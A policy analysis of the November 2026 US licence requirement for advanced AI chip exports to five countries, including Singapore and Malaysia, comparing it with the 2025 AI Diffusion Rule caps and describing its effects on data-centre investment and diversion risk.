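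Cutting off a customer is much less effective after a training run than before it, because the data centre cannot take back model weights the customer has already downloaded. Supervision during the run is also limited, because an operator can measure how much computing a customer does but often cannot tell what the model is for.

Before November 2026, the ability to see who was using chips in Malaysia was also mostly theoretical. Owners could see their chips, but neither Malaysia nor the United States routinely required them to disclose who rented them. In the hard-drive case, a Malaysian company with local directors acted as an intermediary between the data centre and the Chinese user. The argument for rental as a form of control is much stronger if the authorities know who the customers are.

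Whether to allow this use can also depend on whether the chips are used for training or inference. Withholding chips for inference affects a Chinese company only while it lacks them, and the United States can withdraw permission for inference at any time. But a model trained on rented chips remains after access to them ends. The AI Diffusion Rule would have drawn this distinction by letting authorised data centres run finished models for Chinese customers but not train the very largest ones. Section 744.24 sets the same threshold for training and inference, except for recommender systems, and leaves BIS to distinguish between them when it reviews licence applications.

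On the evidence from Malaysia, unrestricted rental was hard to reconcile with a ban on selling the same chips, and its usual defence relied on oversight that hardly existed. Licensed rental is easier to defend because it could give US officials the customer names that Malaysia never collected, provided they approve enough applications to make disclosure worthwhile for operators. If BIS refuses almost everyone, Chinese companies will still want the computing power, and the operators willing to supply it will have a reason to hide who their customers are.

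## The US licence requirement that replaced the caps

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this requirement in a rule that also controls remote access by Chinese companies and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, so Singapore and Malaysia no longer have national limits. BIS instead decides on each application, and buyers cannot look up in advance how many chips they will be able to get.

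### What needs a licence

The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies whatever the buyer wants the chips for. A supplier needs a licence to send one AI server to a Singapore hospital or a thousand to a cloud company. The rule covers the chips and the computers, servers and electronic assemblies that contain them (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

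Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement also applies to transfers within the five countries. Until November, a Malaysian company could sell a used H100 server to another Malaysian company without any government's permission, as long as the buyer had no Chinese parent. The seller now needs a US licence. In principle, the US requirement therefore covers domestic resales, which Malaysia's own permit rule leaves out.

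BIS kept two useful parts of the 2025 rule. One is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, without which the new requirement might not apply to a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Johor. The other is the licence exception for chips that companies will build into other products or store for a later customer. If it works the same way for the five countries, Malaysian electronics factories and Singapore warehouses can operate much as before and need a licence only for delivery to the final customer. But the exception could also help dishonest buyers, who could claim that missing servers are in storage.

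Most of the rest of the 2025 rule is gone, including the control that would have made it hard for companies in Singapore and Malaysia to obtain the weights of the most advanced AI models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that certain advanced processors are controlled data-centre chips unless the factory that makes or packages them can show otherwise. BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. A start-up in Singapore or Penang that designs an advanced processor for another purpose could therefore find it harder to have the chip made.

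BIS released the text on 16 November, three days before it took effect, whereas exporters had four months to prepare for the 2025 rule. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law to issue the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. For orders in progress, Morrison Foerster mentions only a conditional 30-day clause that covers some shipments already in transit.

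The 90-day period applies only to data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Early news reports misstated this. Garekar wrote that the rule would take effect after 90 days, and Johnson wrote that companies with pending sales had 90 days to get licences.

### The diversion finding

BIS's one stated reason for choosing the five countries is that they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Johnson attributes this finding to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. BIS does not give evidence for each country alongside the finding.

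Public evidence helps explain why some of the five countries were included. US prosecutors have described alleged smuggling routes through Malaysia and Thailand. Megaspeed is based in Singapore, and BIS put Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary on its Entity List four days after the rule took effect. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain from the public cases. Taiwan is not among the five, although its prosecutors charged nine people in August over servers that had allegedly gone to China. Taiwan may have been left out because it brought that case itself, but BIS has not said so.

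According to Morrison Foerster, besides covering the five, the rule restores older licence requirements for countries in Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS uses for national security and missile technology concerns, and for the arms-embargoed countries in D:5.

The commerce secretary can extend the licence requirement to more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. If smuggling through Malaysia becomes difficult and brokers look for companies in a country that needs no licence, BIS can add that country without writing a new rule from scratch.

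BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider penalising them with import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. It may put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

Import restrictions are probably the most serious of these threats for Malaysia, which is negotiating over US tariffs until March 2027. BIS makes the threat without explaining what counts as tolerating evasion. Washington could describe Singapore's policy of prosecuting fraud without enforcing US controls as cooperation or as tolerance, depending on its wider relations with Singapore.

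### The exemption for American companies

The five-country licence requirement exempts chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. Suppliers must report these transactions to BIS. Garekar expects a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google need no licences but local and other foreign operators do.

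The exemption clearly applies when an American company buys the chips and installs them in its own building. It is less clear whether it applies when a Malaysian company buys chips to rent all of them to an American one. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". The Malaysian company would be the consignee, because it receives the chips, but it could argue that its American customer is the end user. The same argument would let any local operator with an American customer avoid the requirement, so BIS may not accept it, and a cautious supplier would apply for a licence.

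The exemption also rests on the assumption that an American company is unlikely to divert chips. That is reasonable for Microsoft, but some companies in US smuggling cases, such as ALX Solutions, operated in the United States. A front company with an American parent could in principle receive chips in Johor without a licence. The supplier's report would at least give BIS a record of the sale, which it did not have before.

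### How the requirement compares with Tier 2

The 2025 rule required a licence worldwide, with exceptions, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS applies the new rule to particular named countries and not to most others. The table compares what each rule means for different buyers.

| | Tier 2 under the 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
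|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 790 million TPP per country in ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027 | No fixed limit |
| Ordinary orders | Approval by default up to the limit, then refusal | A decision on each application |
| Small orders | No licence up to about 1,700 H100s a year | The small-order exception seems to have gone |
| American cloud companies | Authorisation, security conditions and a limit of 7% of their AI computing power in any one country | No licence, but the supplier must report |
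| Japanese or Australian cloud companies | Authorisation on similar terms to American ones | Licence |
| Malaysian and Singapore cloud companies | A share of the national limit, or validated status with a ceiling of up to 319,900 H100s | Licence |

It is not yet clear how BIS will treat an ordinary application. In its introduction to the rule, BIS promises case-by-case review for the remote-access control but gives no review policy for the five-country requirement. A Malaysian data centre with large Chinese customers falls under both, so it can expect case-by-case review. For a data centre with only local customers, a presumption of approval would make the licence mostly a formality if the buyer is honest, while case-by-case review would leave the outcome uncertain.

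The caps were easier to predict. BIS planned to publish a running total, so a buyer could have seen how much of Malaysia's allocation was left and judged whether an application could still succeed. Nothing similar exists now, although a large order no longer fails just because other companies in the same country ordered first.

The new rule favours American companies even more than the 2025 caps did. Under the caps, they would have had to qualify for an authorisation and stay within percentage limits. Japanese and Australian companies have lost the most from the change, because they could have applied for the same authorisation as Microsoft and now need a licence, as Malaysian companies do.

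Governments' incentives have also changed. Under the 2025 caps, a country that gave Washington suitable assurances could have doubled its allocation. The new rule's summary describes how BIS can add countries to the list and punish them, but not how a country could get off it. A government that improves its enforcement may still get faster licences, but BIS does not promise this in the summary.

### One order under both systems

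Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor orders 500 servers with eight B200 chips each. The 4,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 144 million and would draw about 8 megawatts.

Under the 2025 rule, if the company had no special status, its supplier would have applied for a licence with the purchase order attached. The order would have used about 18% of Malaysia's three-year allocation. BIS would have approved it by default if other buyers had taken no more than 646 million TPP. If they had already taken 700 million, the allocation would have had room for only 2,500 of the chips.

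The company could also have become a national validated end user. The order is less than a quarter of the lowest ceiling for that status, so the company could have received the servers without a separate licence if it met the conditions.

Under the November 2026 rule, the supplier applies for a licence and the national total does not matter. BIS can consider the data centre's owner and customers. If the company plans to rent more than 333 of the 4,000 chips (about one in twelve) to Chinese companies, the remote-access control also applies. The company cannot tell from a published figure whether BIS will approve the order, and it may have to pay for an empty building while it waits.

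Suppose an American cloud company places the same order for its own site in Johor. In 2025 it would have needed a universal authorisation and, for a new site, 180 days' notice. If its fleet were equal to 3 million H100s, it could have put about 3,325 million TPP in Malaysia, and these servers would have used around 4% of that limit.

In 2026 the American company needs no licence for the servers. Its supplier ships them and sends BIS a report. There is no percentage limit, and the company can place another order the next week. The 333-chip limit for Chinese customers still applies, so the main legal constraint is on which customers the company serves.

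The size of the order also affects the comparison. A Malaysian university that wants ten such servers for research would have needed only a certificate under the 2025 rule, because 80 chips are far below the small-order limit. Its supplier now seems to need a full licence. A Malaysian company with no validated status can now apply for 30,000 B200s, an order the old national allocation ruled out because it was enough for only about 21,900.

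### What each system does about diversion

The 2025 rule would have capped total exports, which would have limited the damage a dishonest buyer could do. The licence requirement lets BIS ask for the name of the data centre, check its ownership and electricity supply, and refuse the sale before anything leaves the factory. This addresses the scheme alleged in the Super Micro case more directly, since no government had to approve those orders.

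Licensing still depends on applicants giving accurate information. The people accused of using false documents and dummy servers in that case could also have submitted a false licence application. But they would have been lying to the US government from the start, and BIS would have had a named site to visit.

Over time, the licences will also give BIS a list, which Malaysia lacks, of who received chips in each country, with suppliers' reports covering American buyers. If BIS shares that list, Malaysian officers can compare it with what is in the data centres. The licences won't help with chips that arrived before November 2026, or with a supplier who sends servers under a false description.

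The new rule is weaker than the caps in one respect. If BIS approves a bad buyer, no national limit applies to how many chips that buyer can obtain. How much this matters depends on how carefully BIS examines large orders and whether it checks on them afterwards.

### Singapore asks for "trusted access"

Within hours of the announcement on 16 November, two Singapore ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies" (quoted in Garekar). A government spokesperson also called Singapore "a trusted international business hub" (quoted in Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

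The phrase "trusted access" resembles the "adequate access" that Singapore sought in February 2025, but Singapore's position is now more difficult. In 2025 its ministers could cite the validated end user system. The new rule exempts the American companies, but local companies have no comparable status, so the government has to negotiate for it.

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, was in San Francisco when the rule came out. She said there was still a strong basis for cooperation with Washington, and that she was encouraged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind continued to set up activities in Singapore (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). These companies are less exposed to the licence requirement than Singaporean companies because they have American parents.

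On 17 November, the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore could facilitate American checks on how companies there use advanced chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore had already facilitated such a check at Megaspeed in June 2025. Letting American officers look at servers in Singapore does not conflict with its policy of not enforcing other countries' export controls, because Washington would impose any penalty.

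Wong thought Singapore could manage the effect on its trade. He said most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, and that he was more concerned about those that companies and data centres use there. The figures Tham gives match those the government gave parliament for the third quarter of 2024, so they may be out of date. But the argument is sound, because the licence requirement depends on where the chips go, and US rules treat goods that only pass through a country as exports to their declared destination. A chip that a company buys through its Singapore office and sends to Texas should therefore not need a licence for Singapore.

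Also on 17 November, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The next day her ministry announced that the two sides had agreed to follow up on "practical arrangements" for continued access. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) also describes an agreement to keep working on the problem, not an exemption. Both governments would benefit from an arrangement in which Singapore helps BIS inspect data centres and BIS approves licences faster, but neither has announced one.

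### Malaysia tells its operators to comply

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the new rules. He told Reuters that they would "give investors and partners clear direction", AsiaOne reports. He also said he was unsure how they would affect companies' financing.

Johari expected companies with customers from outside the United States to face more extensive American checks. Malaysiakini reported that his ministry was seeking clarification through the US embassy and trade representatives, and planned to notify the 117 approved projects only after Washington officially communicated the requirements. The rule took effect the next day, so any operator that waited for the ministry's notice before checking its orders risked breaking it.

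The government was quicker to act on Megaspeed. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) describes its 24 November message to data centres about the seven listed companies as advice, which is weaker than the order some reports mentioned. The ministry also corrected the American list, pointing out that one of the three companies listed under Malaysia, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, was not a Malaysian entity.

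Malaysia has more to lose than Singapore because so many of its data centres are unfinished. Only 55 of the 117 projects were operating in November. Mustaffa reports that the projects have a combined maximum electricity demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, nearly 17 times the existing capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. Existing data centres can keep their chips under the licence requirement, but those of the other 62 projects that are meant for AI and are not American-owned still have to obtain theirs.

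### Investment before and after the rule

YTL Power's shares fell in the week of 10 November, after press reports on Megaspeed's dealings with Nvidia. An analyst told Teoh that the questions were how concentrated YTL's customers were, whether it could enforce its contracts and whether it could find replacements. BIS had not yet issued the licence requirement, so it cannot have caused the fall directly, although investors may have expected something like it.

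Bankers had also reported stalled financing deals by 13 November, three days before the announcement. They expected delays of up to six months while they waited for Washington to clarify its plans. One executive at a local investment bank said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you".

Approvals of new projects seem to have slowed even earlier, in the third quarter. That quarter ended more than a month before the Megaspeed reports, so neither the reports nor the rule explains the slowdown. Quarterly approvals can also change a lot when a few projects are very large.

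After the rule took effect, lenders began to include it in their terms. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that banks increasingly want proof of a US licence before they release money for chips. They are also inspecting lists of customers. The article names three affected deals:

- Bridge Data Centres, which Bain Capital owns, wants to borrow US$6.6 billion, partly for Malaysian sites that serve ByteDance and others. The sale of the loan to other lenders is late because banks including Citi and JPMorgan Chase want stricter protections.
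- Digital Halo wants US$372 million. At least one bank declined to underwrite the whole loan, and others are examining a Malaysian site that serves Alibaba.
- GMI Cloud wanted US$300 million to buy Nvidia chips for a Thai data centre that expected to serve Tencent. A private credit fund stepped back from the loan.

Together these loans total about US$7.3 billion, or 15% of the US$48 billion that the article reports for data-centre lending in South-east Asia. All three projects have or expect a large Chinese customer, so the banks may be more worried about the remote-access control than about the five-country requirement. Borrowing might be much easier for a project with only Malaysian or American customers. The article does not name any borrower that has obtained a licence.

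If a bank will not lend until there is a licence, the deal can stall, because the supplier needs a serious buyer before it applies and the buyer may not be able to commit without the loan. The parties can avoid this by signing a contract that takes effect only if BIS grants the licence, which is slower but not unusual in international trade. Large operators with cash can manage the delay better than small ones, so the requirement may favour them even when BIS treats everyone equally.

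So far the evidence points to delay rather than collapse. Samuel Tan, the Johor property consultant, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". Operators may also keep their electricity contracts. A former project manager said that fixing the price of power early could be worth more than the penalty for not using the power, so signed contracts are a poor guide to how many data centres will open.

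### Objections and the American reply

The strongest objections are that honest buyers, such as a hospital or university in Singapore, have to go through a process designed to catch smugglers, and that their local cloud providers have to compete with American companies that are exempt from it. Experts interviewed in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) also warned of damage to the region's reputation and its plans for AI. If foreign customers see a Singapore or Malaysian address as a warning sign, companies there could lose business even after they get their licences.

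The rule can also be criticised for treating the two countries the same. Singapore has prosecuted alleged fraud over AI servers, inspected Megaspeed jointly with BIS and offered more inspections, while Malaysia still does not know who imports its chips. Giving them equal treatment weakens the argument that better enforcement leads to better access. But a company registered in Singapore can order chips for a Malaysian data centre, as Megaspeed did, so a requirement for only one of the two countries would be easier to avoid.

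The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not answered these complaints in detail. Its press release gave a general justification, saying the United States was committed to promoting American technology abroad "for legitimate commercial purposes" while protecting national security. BIS would presumably tell an honest Malaysian buyer that a licence is available and that the risk of diversion in Malaysia justifies the check.

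That is a fair answer for large orders, where a few weeks of examination do little harm compared with the diversion of thousands of chips. It is much less convincing for small ones. Ten servers for a university would add almost nothing to China's computing power if diverted, and BIS has limited time to spend on each application. A small-order exception with better checks on common ownership than the 2025 version would remove much of the burden on honest buyers without helping smugglers much. BIS could add one after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

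American lawmakers, however, were trying in November to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Wen. Companies in both countries may therefore face further restrictions before they know how the present ones work.
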